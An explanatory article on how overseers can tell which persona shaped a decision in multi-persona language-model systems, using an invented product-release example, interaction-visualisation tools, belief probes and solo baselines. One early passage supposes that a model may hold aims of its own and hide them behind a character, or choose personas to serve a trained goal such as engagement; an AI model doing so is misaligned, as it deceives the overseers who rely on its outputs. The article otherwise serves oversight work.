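# Explaining which persona influenced a decision in a multi-persona language-model system

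## What a multi-persona system is and what its overseer needs to know

A multi-persona system is software that reaches a decision through an exchange among several characters played by language models (programs that generate text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude). One character might argue for a proposal, another might look for faults in it, and a third might consider the law. Often a single model plays them all. Developers hope that characters with different roles will catch one another's mistakes, and researchers have tried the idea on medical diagnosis, fake news, phishing emails and software flaws. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of one large family of these systems, in which the characters argue about the same task over several rounds. Fourteen of the studies date from 2023 and 70 from 2025, although the search ended in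 July of that year.

Someone, such as a doctor or a product manager, usually has to answer for the system's decision. This overseer must understand, check or overrule the decision, and will ask which persona was behind it. "Behind it" can mean at least four things, which can point to different personas in the same conversation.

### Personas and the model that plays them

A persona is a role, with its own traits and aims, that someone has prompted or trained a language model to play. The developer usually writes it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first. Motger and colleagues sort a persona's contents into background (an inspector of web addresses, for example), personality (stubborn, easy-going, harshly critical) and stance (prosecution or defence). In one experiment in their review, stubborn agents influenced the group's final value more than suggestible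 ones did. In about 18% of the 151 system designs they counted, the software creates personas during the run to suit the task, so an overseer may encounter personas that no person chose.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an account of why one model can play many parts. During pre-training, a model learns to predict how documents continue. To predict a quarrel on a web forum well, it needs some representation of what each person in the quarrel wants and believes, so it learns to simulate many characters. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the helpful one that chatbot users normally meet. On this account, the model is something like an author or an actor, and the Assistant is one of its characters. The Assistant remains the default. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a model set to play the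 Assistant at first gives low probability to text written in another role, and adjusts only as it sees more of that text.

Marks and colleagues say they do not know how much of a model's behaviour the account covers. The model may only run the simulation, with all the goal-seeking belonging to the characters. Alternatively, something in the model may have aims of its own and use the character to hide them. Between these two possibilities, a simple mechanism might pick whichever character serves a goal instilled by training, such as keeping the user engaged. An overseer who asks only which persona influenced a decision is assuming that the decision came from the personas.

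A named persona may also be too indefinite to hold responsible for a decision. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reserves the word "persona" for a stable profile that can be identified again, and regards many of the characters a model plays as too fleeting to qualify. Some evidence suggests that assigned personas do leave detectable traces in what a model writes. In a simulated online community, *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell from a post which of 43 personas had written it. The classifier was right 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance. It still got about two posts in three wrong, so an overseer would still want name labels.

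*ANIMASK* (2026) put models into story worlds as characters and compared each character's choice with the same model's choice without the persona. Over 3,846 choices in 40 stories, the model's default choice was one the persona would accept about three times in four. A committee of advisers may behave differently from fictional characters, but if something similar holds there, the model would have raised many of a sceptic's objections without a sceptic in the prompt. This point applies widely because all the participants in a debate shared one underlying model in 81.5% of the designs that Motger and colleagues counted.

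### An invented example and the names of its parts

In an invented example, a company has to decide whether to release a night light for children. Its software runs four personas on one model. The Advocate, the Sceptic and the Lawyer can open a shared file of test reports, but the Chair can read only the conversation.

The Advocate writes first. It argues for release and mentions that the shops need stock by 1 March. The Sceptic writes next and points out that the file contains no overheating test. The Lawyer independently finds the same gap, reports it, and warns of legal claims if the company sells the lamp untested. The Chair then decides to hold the release, run the overheating test, and get the result before 1 March. It writes that it is following the Lawyer's advice.

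Each of the four is a persona agent, meaning a persona that takes its own turns in a conversation, usually through separate calls to a model. The trace is the ordered record of the run. It holds the prompts, the messages, the tool calls (such as opening the file), any choices about who speaks or what goes to whom, and the final decision. A decision point is a place in the trace where one agent reads its context, the text it is given at that moment, and writes one message. The night-light trace has four. An orchestrator is an agent that decides who speaks, what each agent sees, or how to combine the answers. The Chair is an orchestrator because it decides how to combine the answers.

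The term "multi-persona" is used in different ways. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reserves it for interfaces that present several characters to the user, and uses "multi-agent" for autonomous agents that divide up a complex task. The night-light system could be both. The distinction still matters to an overseer because an interface can present characters that had no part in a decision and leave out agents that did.

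### Three ways to arrange the voices

In the night-light system, separate agents write to a shared conversation. Each has its own prompt, and a developer can give each its own memory, tools or even its own model. Several research systems use this arrangement to stage an inner dialogue:

- Magee, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *The Drama Machine*, built a character out of two agents with names from Freud. The Ego talks to the outside world. After a set number of turns the Superego steps in and criticises what the Ego has heard and said.
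- Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Layered Consciousness with Multi-Agent Large Language Models*, gave one agent each to self-awareness, preconsciousness (social norms) and unconsciousness (hidden impulses). Faced with "My son has locked my car!", the three talk until a check finds enough agreement, and the system then produces a "Final Action", such as a frustrated remark. The unconscious agent proved too polite at first, because safety training held back its impulses, so the researchers trained a separate small model for the part.
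- Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *InnerPond*, turned a person's own inner voices into agents, with names like "Myself, Seeking Stability", for 17 young adults who were choosing between two careers. The orchestrator is a control prompt that manages the turns. The designers dropped an early version that looked like a debating ring, because it implied that one voice must win. The system gives no verdict, and the person does the deciding.

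A developer can also have one model call write all the parts. *Solo Performance Prompting*, the method in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (2023), asks a single model to identify useful personas for a task, play them, and have them work on the answer together over several turns. The output reads like a discussion, but the trace contains only one decision point, the call that produced the whole exchange. The model wrote every line with the same instructions and all the earlier lines in view, so no persona had private information, and no two personas can have found the same thing independently. If the night-light conversation had come from one call, the Lawyer's discovery would be much weaker confirmation of the Sceptic's.

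An overseer cannot always tell from the transcript whether one call wrote the whole dialogue or separate agents did. *SPASM* (2026) proves that, for a fixed model, any distribution of dialogues that can be generated under one global configuration can also be generated role by role, with each role under its own configuration. This is because a developer can give every role the same configuration. A transcript that one call could have written could therefore also have come from separate agents, so the overseer needs the trace, which records the calls.

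Voices can also appear without a prompt that asks for them, in the reasoning a single model writes before its answer. The model may propose something, object to it, and reply to the objection. These voices have no names or clear boundaries, so someone has to identify them before asking about their influence.

### How an exchange becomes a decision

Designers tend to pick a decision rule for accuracy. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) varied the rule while keeping the underlying model the same, and found that consensus did best on knowledge questions, while voting and a single judge did better on logic. The choice of rule also matters to the overseer because it changes what a persona has to do to influence the result.

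Motger and colleagues found that 46.4% of the 97 designs that specified a decision rule used majority voting. Agents in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) could cast one vote, rank the answers, approve as many as they liked, or divide up to 25 points among them. Under any of these rules, a persona can influence the outcome through its own ballot and through the ballots of others it persuades. Some designs also weight each vote by the agent's stated confidence, so a persona can gain influence just by claiming to be more confident.

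Under a consensus rule, the agents keep talking until enough of them agree, which may mean more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them. An agent can then influence the decision only by persuading others to change their positions. In tests on legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that smaller models (around 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network) often adopted the first or dominant line of argument uncritically, even when it was badly wrong. Voting protected them from this because each agent kept its own analysis until the end. Larger models generally did better with consensus. An overseer who sees small models agree unanimously may therefore learn little more than which one spoke first.

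In 39.1% of the designs in the review by Motger and colleagues, a designated agent, or judge, makes the final decision. Because everything passes through the judge, the number of personas on each side matters only as far as the judge takes it into account. To explain which persona influenced the decision, an overseer therefore needs to know what influenced the judge.

In other designs an orchestrator sums up the discussion, and its summary becomes the answer or the only thing that a judge reads. Agents with a summarising role appear in 21.9% of the designs. A point that the summary leaves out can reach the outcome only through personas whom it had already persuaded, and the summariser may have more influence than any of the debaters while arguing for nothing. (An orchestrator that the overseer cannot see makes this worse.)

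In the night-light case, the decision rule determines whether the Sceptic or the Lawyer could have changed the result alone. If the three advisers had voted, these two would have outvoted the Advocate two to one, and the company would still have held the release. But either the Sceptic or the Lawyer could have reversed that result by voting the other way. When the Chair decides, neither can do so alone, because one credible report of the missing test is enough to persuade the Chair.

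### Four senses of influence

Two more facts complete the example. If someone had asked the Chair privately for its view after each message, it would have answered "release" after the Advocate's, "hold" after the Sceptic's and still "hold" after the Lawyer's. And if nobody had mentioned the missing test, the Chair would have released the lamp. Here is how the four senses of influence come out:

| Sense of influence | What the overseer asks | Answer in the night-light case |
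|---|---|---|
| Being credited | Whom does the decision name? | The Lawyer |
| Having one's content used | Whose facts, words or proposals appear in the decision? | The Advocate for the date; the Sceptic, the Lawyer or both for the missing test |
| Changing another agent's position | After whose message did the Chair change its mind? | The Sceptic |
| Changing the outcome | Without whose message would the company have released the lamp? | Nobody's alone; the Sceptic's and the Lawyer's together |

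Credit is the easiest of these to read, but also the easiest to get wrong. The Chair's sentence about the Lawyer is also language-model output, and it need not match what produced the decision. The Chair may mention legal advice simply because it sounds like a respectable reason. Use of content is more reliable evidence, because anyone can compare the decision with the messages. The date of 1 March appears only in the Advocate's message, so the Advocate shaped the plan despite losing the argument. The missing test is harder to trace because two messages mention it and both drew on the same file. Comparing the wording may not show which message the Chair relied on.

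To detect a change of position, the overseer needs to know what the Chair thought before it announced anything, which ordinary conversation does not record. A change in outcome is harder to establish because it depends on a run that never happened. Magee and colleagues looked for influence in roughly this sense when they staged two scenes, a job interview and a detective story, with and without the Superego. Their comparison works for a single critic. In the night-light case, however, if either the Sceptic or the Lawyer were removed, the other would still report the gap, so removing one persona at a time would make it seem that neither mattered. Shapley values, a method from game theory, can divide the credit in such cases.

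No single sense of influence is the right one for every purpose. Suppose the overseer learns that the Lawyer's legal warning was mistaken. An overseer relying on the credit line would conclude that the decision no longer has a basis and the lamp can go on sale. But the file still has no overheating test, the Sceptic had already pointed this out, and the Chair had already agreed. The overseer needs the outcome sense to judge whether to overrule the decision, and the credit line and the content to correct the minutes.

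### What the two kinds of display take as data

Tools that help with these questions draw on two kinds of data. An interaction visualisation shows which agent said what to whom, when, and in reply to what. Motger and colleagues give a notation that effectively specifies the data it needs. The agents and their channels form a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of agents and (u, v) is in E if agent u can send messages to agent v. At each step, some channels carry a message. A display can draw the agents as points and the messages as arrows, or lay the messages out along a timeline.

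Such a display has to record both what the sender wrote and what the receiver read. The two are identical in 86.1% of the designs, but 10.6% shorten messages on the way. Agents communicate in ordinary language in nearly all the designs (99.3%). The review found just one approach in which agents exchange strings of numbers and convert them to words only at the end. An overseer of that system could see which agents exchanged messages but couldn't read them.

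A model visualisation displays what happens inside the model while it reads and writes. It uses numbers from the network itself, including activations, which the network computes for every token (a word or part of a word), and attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. Marks and colleagues describe two findings that such a display could build on. One group of researchers found directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and named them persona vectors. Another found an "Assistant Axis", along which a model drifts away from its default character, for instance during emotional conversations.

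For the night-light run, an interaction visualisation would show the Sceptic's and the Lawyer's messages both reaching the Chair, and the Chair's sentence naming only the Lawyer. A model visualisation might show strong attention to the Sceptic's line as the Chair writes "hold". Neither shows a run with one of those messages removed, so neither is enough by itself to establish whose message changed the outcome. A model visualisation also requires the model's internal numbers. Of the designs in the review, 43.7% ran only on closed models, whose providers don't share those numbers, so the overseer of such a system will usually have only the messages to work with.

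## Displays of the conversation between personas

Even a small task can produce more conversation than an overseer can comfortably follow. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, examined two runs in which a team of five agents tried to answer a factual question by searching the web. The runs took 71 and 90 messages, and their logs were 6,368 and 7,230 words long. Keeping track of who held which view, on what grounds, and when that changed is harder than reading that many words. Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Within the MDT Room*, gave eight clinicians a debate among AI medical specialists as running text, and all eight had trouble keeping track of these things. One of them said that people notice a disagreement in a real meeting because somebody interrupts, whereas the transcript showed two conflicting views in neighbouring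 paragraphs with nothing to mark the conflict.

An interaction visualisation is meant to spare the overseer that work. To do so, it has to omit information, most of it before anything appears on the screen.

### From log to picture

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2024) built an early tool of this kind, *AgentLens*, and tried it on Reverie, a simulated town where 25 language-model agents go about their day, talk to one another and remember things. The agents don't make decisions for anyone, but visualizing their log takes much the same steps as visualizing a debate.

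The developer first adds code that records an event whenever an agent performs an operation. In an operation, the smallest unit in the scheme, the agent perceives its surroundings or acts on them, stores or updates a memory, or makes a decision, usually by calling the language model. Operations with a common goal make up a task, which may be perceiving, thinking or acting. A single agent can generate hundreds of events at once, many of them near-duplicates.

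AgentLens groups events into behaviours. A behaviour is everything that one agent did over a stretch of time. If s(t, i) is the set of operations that agent i performed at time t, then its behaviour from t₀ to t₁ is the union of these sets over that period. Long behaviours contain shorter ones, which contain tasks, which contain operations. The definition doesn't specify where one behaviour ends and the next begins, so the software places the boundaries where it detects changes in meaning.

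It does so in two stages. A separate language model, which takes no part in the simulation, writes a short description of what the agent did at each time point. A second model turns each description into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity k of two descriptions is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which equals 1 when they point the same way. For a stretch of n descriptions, Lu and colleagues use a cost that works out as

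c = n − (1/n) × (the sum of k over all pairs in the stretch, counting each description with itself).

For a window of n descriptions, c is n times one minus their average similarity, so it is zero when all the descriptions match and grows as they vary. The software slides two adjoining windows along the timeline, computes d = c(both windows together) − c(left) − c(right), and cuts the timeline where d peaks. Suppose each window holds ten descriptions, and the agent sleeps through the left window and writes through the right one. The descriptions within each window match, so c is 0 for each. If a sleeping description and a writing description have a similarity of 0.2, c is 8 for the two windows together, so d is 8. If the agent had slept throughout, d would be 0.

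With this method, AgentLens reduced a writer's morning of 4,000 time points to five behaviours, one of which was "dedicated writing". Running the method again on that behaviour split it into five smaller ones, such as gathering ideas and brainstorming. Users see these smaller behaviours when they zoom in.

AgentLens then links behaviours to their causes, using two kinds of evidence. Some agent frameworks record which stored memory an agent retrieved for a decision. The software can trace that record back to the operation that created the memory, which Lu and colleagues call an explicit cause. Where the log has no such record, the software looks for implicit causes by comparing texts. An operation counts as a possible cause of another if it didn't come later and the similarity of their texts exceeds a set threshold. The software then links the behaviours that contain these operations.

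An explicit cause shows that some content was in front of the model when it decided, but not that the content made a difference. An implicit cause shows only that two texts are similar and which came first. In the night-light run, the Lawyer found the missing overheating test by reading the file. But its message came after the Sceptic's and made the same point, so the similarity rule would probably list the Sceptic as a cause by mistake. The rule can also miss real causes. If the Sceptic had merely asked "What happens when a child leaves it on all night?", and this had led the Lawyer to read the file, the two messages might have been too different for the rule to connect them. Lu and colleagues speak of "potential causes", and an overseer should read the links that way.

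### Time lanes

The main view of AgentLens shows each agent as a curve with its own colour. Time runs from left to right, and the curve's height shows the agent's location in the town. Where agents interact, the software draws their curves closer together and fills the area between them. Clicking on a curve opens a more detailed timeline of that agent, in which orange lines connect a chosen operation to its possible causes.

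Advisers in a conversation have no location, so height can simply stand for the persona. That gives each persona a horizontal lane, with a box for every message. The night-light run then looks like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | Release; shops need stock by 1 March | | | |
| Sceptic | | No overheating test in the file | | |
| Lawyer | | | Same gap; risk of legal claims | |
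| Chair | | | | Hold and test before 1 March; credits the Lawyer |

The overseer can use the lanes to rule out some influences. For example, the Advocate cannot have been answering the Sceptic, because the Sceptic had not yet written anything. If the display also draws an arrow from each message to the agents that received it, the overseer can check whether all three advisers' messages reached the Chair before it decided. A message that reached the Chair after the decision, or never reached it, cannot have influenced the decision directly.

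The lanes don't show how much each persona influenced the decision. In the example, the Chair would already have answered "hold" after the Sceptic's message, although the Lawyer's box is right next to the decision and looks like the one that settled it. Personas that speak often can also look more influential than they were. If the Advocate had repeated its case six times, its lane would have been the fullest on the screen, but the decision would still have gone against it.

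The size of a box can also mislead, depending on what it represents. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for agents that work on a task for hours. Its views include a drawn office, with each agent at a desk, and a timeline in clock time. A long stretch on the timeline may only mean that a tool was slow. AGDebugger, a tool for developers by Epperson and colleagues, avoids this by showing each message as a rectangle in a vertical column, with the newest at the bottom. Users can colour the rectangles by message type, sender or recipient.

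The type matters because agents in that framework also log "thoughts", which they don't send to anyone. AgentGUI likewise separates an agent's reasoning from its tool requests and the responses to them. If a display showed thoughts and messages in the same kind of box, an overseer might think the Sceptic persuaded the Chair with an argument that the Chair never received.

### Reply and argument maps

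A reply map sets aside most of the timing and shows what each message was responding to. Liu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *PERSPECTRA*, made one for researchers who want to discuss a proposal with a panel of AI experts. The experts post in a forum with threads, and a "mind map" beside the forum shows the posts and replies as nodes. Most of the information is in the lines. Each carries one of five labels:

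- ISSUE opens a question or sub-topic.
- CLAIM states a position that the speaker will defend.
- SUPPORT gives reasons for something already said.
- REBUT argues against an earlier claim or its support.
- QUESTION asks for a justification or clarification.

The labels come from theories of argument. In Perspectra they are also the moves an agent can choose from when it writes, so a label records the kind of move the agent was making, which the text may not carry out. Hovering over a line shows the agent's stated rationale. Zooming in replaces the keywords on the nodes with summaries, and clicking on a node leads to the original post.

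The map for the night light starts with an ISSUE, "Should we release the lamp?" The Advocate's CLAIM attaches to the issue, and the Sceptic's REBUT attaches to that claim. The Lawyer's message could attach to the Advocate's claim as a second REBUT, since the Lawyer found the gap independently, or to the Sceptic's message as a SUPPORT, since it confirms what the Sceptic wrote. The Chair's decision attaches to the Lawyer's message, the only message the Chair cites.

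This map shows an overseer who disagreed with whom and why. It also shows that the Advocate never answered the objection about the test, which is useful to know before approving the decision. But the map is a poor guide to influence, because the same four messages can be arranged to show different paths to the decision. If the Lawyer's message is placed under the Advocate's claim, the line from the issue to the decision bypasses the Sceptic, and the message that would have changed the Chair's mind looks like a dead end. Moving the Lawyer's message under the Sceptic's puts the Sceptic back on the path, but it also implies that the Sceptic prompted the Lawyer.

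A reply link records which message an agent was addressing, but the agent may have read everything said so far. The personas that others name and quote collect the most links, so a map of these links mainly measures how often each persona is credited. None of Perspectra's five labels stands for a concession, so a persona that gave way would have to show it by supporting the other side.

One persona can also influence another without any reply linking them. In one trial of AgentLens, a user gave an agent, Isabella Rodriguez, a plan to hold a Valentine's Day party, then searched the other agents' memories for the word "party". The news spread mostly through conversations. For example, Isabella told Ayesha Khan, who later told John Smith. But Sam Moore remembered the party without having talked to anybody about it, because he had been writing his novel in the same room while two other agents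 discussed the party. A map of replies would have left him out, and the user found him only because AgentLens also records where agents are and what they remember. Similarly, a persona in a committee may read a shared conversation and be persuaded by a message it never replies to.

A display can map the things that agents mention as well as the replies between them. *Targeted and Traceable Investigation of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogue* (Hua, Coscia and Endert, 2026) describes a display of this kind, made for a visual analysis contest in which contestants had to explain which internal messages among AI agents at a property technology company had led to an improper release of information. Hua and colleagues combined each round of dialogue into one text and extracted a knowledge graph, a network of items and the relations between them. Such a network can connect two messages about the same document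 even if neither replies to the other. The user picks an actor in the network, and the software condenses the region around it into a single node, using the contest's question as a guide to what is relevant. Much of what the node keeps therefore depends on the question.

Some network diagrams are drawn from a plan or a system's design rather than from the trace. *AgentCoord* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2024) draws its diagram before the run. A user states a goal, a language model drafts an outline of the plan, assigns agents to each task and specifies how they should work together, and the user revises all this on the screen. AgentCoord later links the results back to the plan, which helps with what its designers call a "text jam", but an arrow in the plan still shows only what was intended. *MyAG* (Zhang, 2026) keeps three graphs separate for a related reason: one for the components and what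 each may access, one for the intended order of work, and one for what actually ran. For the night light, the first graph would connect the file of test reports to the three advisers but not to the Chair. The overseer could conclude that the Chair did not learn from the file that a test was missing, but would need the trace to find out which adviser it learned this from.

### Layered summaries

Developers need a shorter display for long runs than a map of every message. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight developers of multi-agent systems, who said they often had to take notes and reorganise the log before they could look for a fault. DiLLS organises the log for them into three layers, borrowed from a theory of human work. The activity is the whole job, the actions are the steps towards it, and the operations are the concrete things that agents did. The tool is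 for systems in which an orchestrator assigns the work.

The top layer is a table with a row for each action, grouped by plan. The columns give the action's description, its status (completed, failed or not started), the agents involved and the progress made. In the progress column, a series of markers shows which operations moved the action forward and which did not. A warning sign between two plans marks where the system abandoned one and tried another. Clicking on a group of markers opens a list of the operations they represent, and clicking on an operation opens the log.

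DiLLS fills part of the table from the system's answers to prompts that ask it to evaluate itself and report its progress. These answers add information that was not in the log, such as why a plan failed, and save developers much guesswork. But an orchestrator's explanation of why it changed its plan is also language-model output, and the overseer has no better reason to trust it than to trust the Chair's sentence about the Lawyer.

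In the night-light case, the table might list the actions "make the case for release", "check the safety evidence", "assess legal risk" and "decide", each marked as completed and as having made progress. This would be a fair account of the work, but the overseer could not tell from it which finding the decision was based on, because an action can advance the task without affecting the outcome.

A greater danger is that the summary omits the message that mattered. Suppose a model condenses the night-light conversation to "The advisers discussed timing and safety, and the Lawyer recommended a delay." This is accurate but leaves out the Sceptic. The processing methods make such omissions quite likely. In the writer's timeline, for instance, Lu and colleagues noticed brief spikes when the agent formed a new memory or perceived something new. They treat these spikes as minor parts of the longer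 behaviour around them because the spikes have no lasting effect on what the agent is doing. This is sensible for somebody writing a novel, but in a debate such a spike could be a one-line objection that determines the decision.

The usual remedy is to link every summary back to the raw text. DiLLS and Perspectra have such links, and in AGDebugger, clicking a rectangle scrolls the history to the full message. AgentLens has a particularly useful link from a decision's icon to the context that the language model received when it made the decision. For the Chair, this would show whether the context included the Sceptic's objection and in what words.

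Links like these help an overseer check what the summary includes, but they're less help with what it omits, since there is no phrase about the Sceptic to click on. To find omissions, the overseer needs to be able to search the log without starting from the summary. The filters in DiLLS can list everything a chosen agent did, and the keyword search in AgentLens does something similar for memories. A display could also mark every message that no summary covers. No link can recover what the system didn't store. Perspectra, for example, keeps an agent's final rationale and a summary of its tool use, but discards the full reasoning in between to keep the history readable.

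### Several runs side by side

The same system can reach different decisions from the same input because language models generate text partly at random. Comparing repeated runs may show the overseer where they diverge. The runs are hard to align, however, because two runs can do the same thing in a different order and with different agents.

*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) aligns runs by what each has found out so far. The software turns each of the orchestrator's messages into an embedding, ignoring all other messages, and splits the sequence where the similarity between neighbouring messages falls below a threshold. A language model describes each segment, and the software merges overlapping descriptions into proposed milestones. The user then edits, splits or adds to these, and the comparison uses only the milestones the user confirms.

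The main display is a Sankey diagram, a flow chart made of bands of varying width. The milestones run from left to right, and the width of each band shows how many runs went that way. Green bands show runs that succeeded, red bands show runs that failed, and orange bands show runs that failed at first and then recovered. Selecting a band shows a row for each run, with blocks coloured by the type of agent, so a run stuck in a loop appears as a string of blocks in one colour. A separate view shows the original logs without any summary.

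A developer used InconLens on five runs that had failed to complete a task involving rebalancing an investment portfolio. Some runs had kept searching websites for prices without success, while others had switched to writing a script to fetch them and got further. If she had read the logs one at a time, she might well have attributed the failures to unrelated bad luck.

Adapting this to personas would take some work. The colours mark whether a run succeeded or failed, but a committee's decision may have no known right answer, so they would have to show which decision each run reached. The choice of messages is a bigger problem. The night-light Chair writes only once, at the end, so its messages alone would yield no milestones before the decision, and the user would have to add the Sceptic's discovery by hand. The display might then show that the company released the lamp only in runs where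 both the Sceptic and the Lawyer overlooked the gap. This would be a good clue but not proof, because separate runs differ in many other ways.

AGDebugger lets the user edit an earlier message and see how the conversation changes. It saves the state of every agent before it processes each new message, so after an edit it can restore the agents to that point and continue in a new session. The overview shows each session in its own column, with a dash where it branches off and the shared earlier messages in a fainter shade. For tasks with a known answer, a tick or a cross shows whether the session's answer was correct. The restoration is only meant to be "good enough". An agent that was browsing the web returns to the same address and the same place on the page, but the rest of the website's state is lost.

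*Beyond the Black Box* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents VISTA, a system that does something similar for a single model that reasons over many turns. A user can edit any message in the history and then continue or open a parallel session, with the same model or another one. VISTA can also draw a tree of how the reasoning steps depend on one another. A language model infers these links from the conversation, so they are an interpretation of the text, much like the labels on an argument map. Comparing an edited session with the original comes closer to showing influence in the outcome sense than any other display here, although a single pair of sessions is weak evidence when the model's choice of words is partly random.

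### A panel of medical specialists

MDTRoom, which Kuai and colleagues designed for rare diseases, is the tool closest to a group of expert personas deciding together. MDT stands for multidisciplinary team, a group of doctors from several specialties who meet to discuss a difficult case. The clinician describes the case in ordinary prose, and a language model sorts the description into items such as symptoms, laboratory results and scans, which the clinician can correct. The clinician then picks the AI specialists, which debate the case in rounds. The clinician remains responsible for the diagnosis.

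A timeline across the top has a card for each round, with a stacked bar showing how the specialists' support divides among the competing diagnoses. Below the timeline, each specialist has an opinion card showing its current diagnosis, how many findings and pieces of literature it referred to, and whether it has changed its view since the previous round. A strip between the rounds lists which specialists switched diagnoses, and from what to what. An optional flow diagram follows each specialist through all the rounds, though some clinicians found it cluttered when there were many diagnoses.

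The patient's data stay on the screen throughout, and badges on each item show which specialists relied on it and for which diagnosis. When two specialists use the same item to argue for different diagnoses, it gets a Conflict badge, which changes to Resolved if a later round settles the disagreement. Another panel lists the disagreements as cards. Each card shows the specialists involved, a colour-coded tag for each competing diagnosis, and a history of when the conflict arose, who changed their opinion and when it ended. Selecting a card highlights the disputed data and the messages about them. If a specialist has misread something, the clinician can select the relevant items, write a correction and send it to that specialist alone. The revised opinion then appears as a new round, and the earlier rounds remain available for comparison.

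This arrangement separates information that a reply map combines. If the night-light advisers replaced the doctors, the file of test reports would carry badges for the Sceptic and the Lawyer, both under "hold". The overseer would immediately see that the two objections rested on the same evidence and would not count them as independent confirmation of each other.

The badges would miss some disagreements. The Advocate argued from the shops' need for stock and may never have referred to the test file. In that case, no persona used the file to argue for release, so it would get no Conflict badge, even though its contents were the best argument against the Advocate. A badge also records what a specialist cited in its reasoning, which is not necessarily what influenced its conclusion.

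The strip of changed opinions comes closest to answering the overseer's question, because it shows positions and not just messages. But it shows only the positions that specialists announced, once a round. If the cardiologist switches diagnosis in the third round, the strip shows both diagnoses. Every other specialist spoke in the second round, so the strip doesn't show which of them, if any, influenced the switch.

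## Measuring which persona changed another's position

To find out which message changed a persona's position, an overseer needs to know that position between messages, even when the persona doesn't state it. A belief probe can measure it. The software asks the persona a question, such as "Should the company hold the lamp back?", and records the answer. This happens outside the conversation, so the other personas see neither the question nor the answer.

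### From probe readings to arrows

The software keeps an exposure log of whose messages each agent had in its context and when. It also probes a listener's position just before and just after the listener reads a message. If the position changed, the display draws an arrow from the speaker to the listener. The arrows form an influence graph, which, unlike a reply map, can include a persona that moved another without ever getting a reply.

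In the night-light run, the Chair's only change of mind follows the Sceptic's message, so a yes-or-no probe gives one arrow, from the Sceptic to the Chair. A graded probe can pick up smaller movements. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) used one with seven options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The software reads the probability that the model gives to each option, and not just the option it would pick. If the options have numbers k from 0 to 6, and p(k) is the probability of option k, the score is

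b = (1/6) × (the sum of k × p(k) over the seven options).

The score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the statement is "The company should hold the lamp back", and the Chair's probability is split equally between "lean to agree" (4) and "somewhat agree" (5). Then b = 4.5/6 = 0.75. If the Chair had scored 0.30 after the Advocate's message, 0.75 after the Sceptic's and 0.90 after the Lawyer's, the Sceptic's arrow would have a weight of 0.45 and the Lawyer's 0.15. The yes-or-no probe would not have detected the Lawyer's contribution.

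These weights depend on the speaking order. The scale stops at 1, so a late speaker has less room to move the Chair. If the Lawyer had spoken before the Sceptic, the Lawyer would probably have the heavier arrow. In many debates, each agent also reads all the others' latest messages at once, so probing a listener before and after a round shows that the group moved it, but not which member did.

A graded probe needs only the probabilities of a few possible answers. The researchers got these from closed models, including GPT-4o, so an overseer can sometimes use the method without access to the model's activations.

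### The solo baseline

Language models often change their answers when they reconsider a question, so a change in a persona's position after another persona's message does not necessarily mean that the message caused it. For example, the night-light Advocate might notice the missing overheating test when it rereads the test reports, without any help from the Sceptic.

A solo baseline measures how often an agent changes its answer without reading the other agents' messages. The software returns the agent to the same starting point and gives it the same question, its own earlier answer and the same number of further turns, but leaves out those messages. The number of turns has to match because each extra turn lets the model write more reasoning, which alone can change its answer. The net effect of the messages is the percentage of runs in which the agent changes its answer after reading them,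 minus the percentage in which it does so without them.

Suppose the Advocate turns to "hold" in 12 of 20 runs after reading the Sceptic, and in 7 of 20 runs when it rethinks alone. The net effect is 60% − 35% = 25 percentage points. To see how far chance could have produced this, the overseer can work out the standard error of the difference:

√(0.60 × 0.40/20 + 0.35 × 0.65/20) ≈ 0.153.

The approximate 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (about 30 points), or −5 to +55 points. Twenty runs are too few to tell whether the Sceptic had no effect on the Advocate or a very large one. If the rates stayed the same over 100 runs of each kind, the interval would narrow to about +12 to +38 points.

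The baseline also affects how an overseer should read a single run. Even if both rates are exact, about 7 of every 12 changes after the Sceptic's message would have happened without it, assuming the message never stops the Advocate from changing. So when the overseer sees one such change, the chance that the message was necessary is about 5 in 12. If the display draws an arrow from one run without giving the baseline, the overseer can't see this uncertainty.

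### Which changes come from other agents

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, used this baseline to divide changes of stance into kinds. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. The researchers then took 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, and had each copy answer again in three separate calls. In one it reconsidered alone, in another it saw the others' answers, and in the last it saw their answers and reasoning. That gave 5,200 cases, each a pairing of one agent with one question:

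| Kind | What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration instability | Changed its answer when alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Strict conformity | Kept its answer when alone, but took another agent's answer after seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Reasoning-only adoption | Kept its answer in both those conditions, but took another agent's answer after seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
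| Other | Changed in some other way, such as to an answer that no other agent had given | 143 | 2.8% |
| Stable | Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Agents changed their answers in 46.9% of cases after seeing the others' answers and in 37.0% when alone, a net effect of about 10 points. Strict conformity, however, makes up 18.5% of the cases. The net effect is smaller because seeing the others' answers also kept some agents from changing. In 1,094 cases the agent changed only when it saw the others' answers, and in 581 it changed only when alone.

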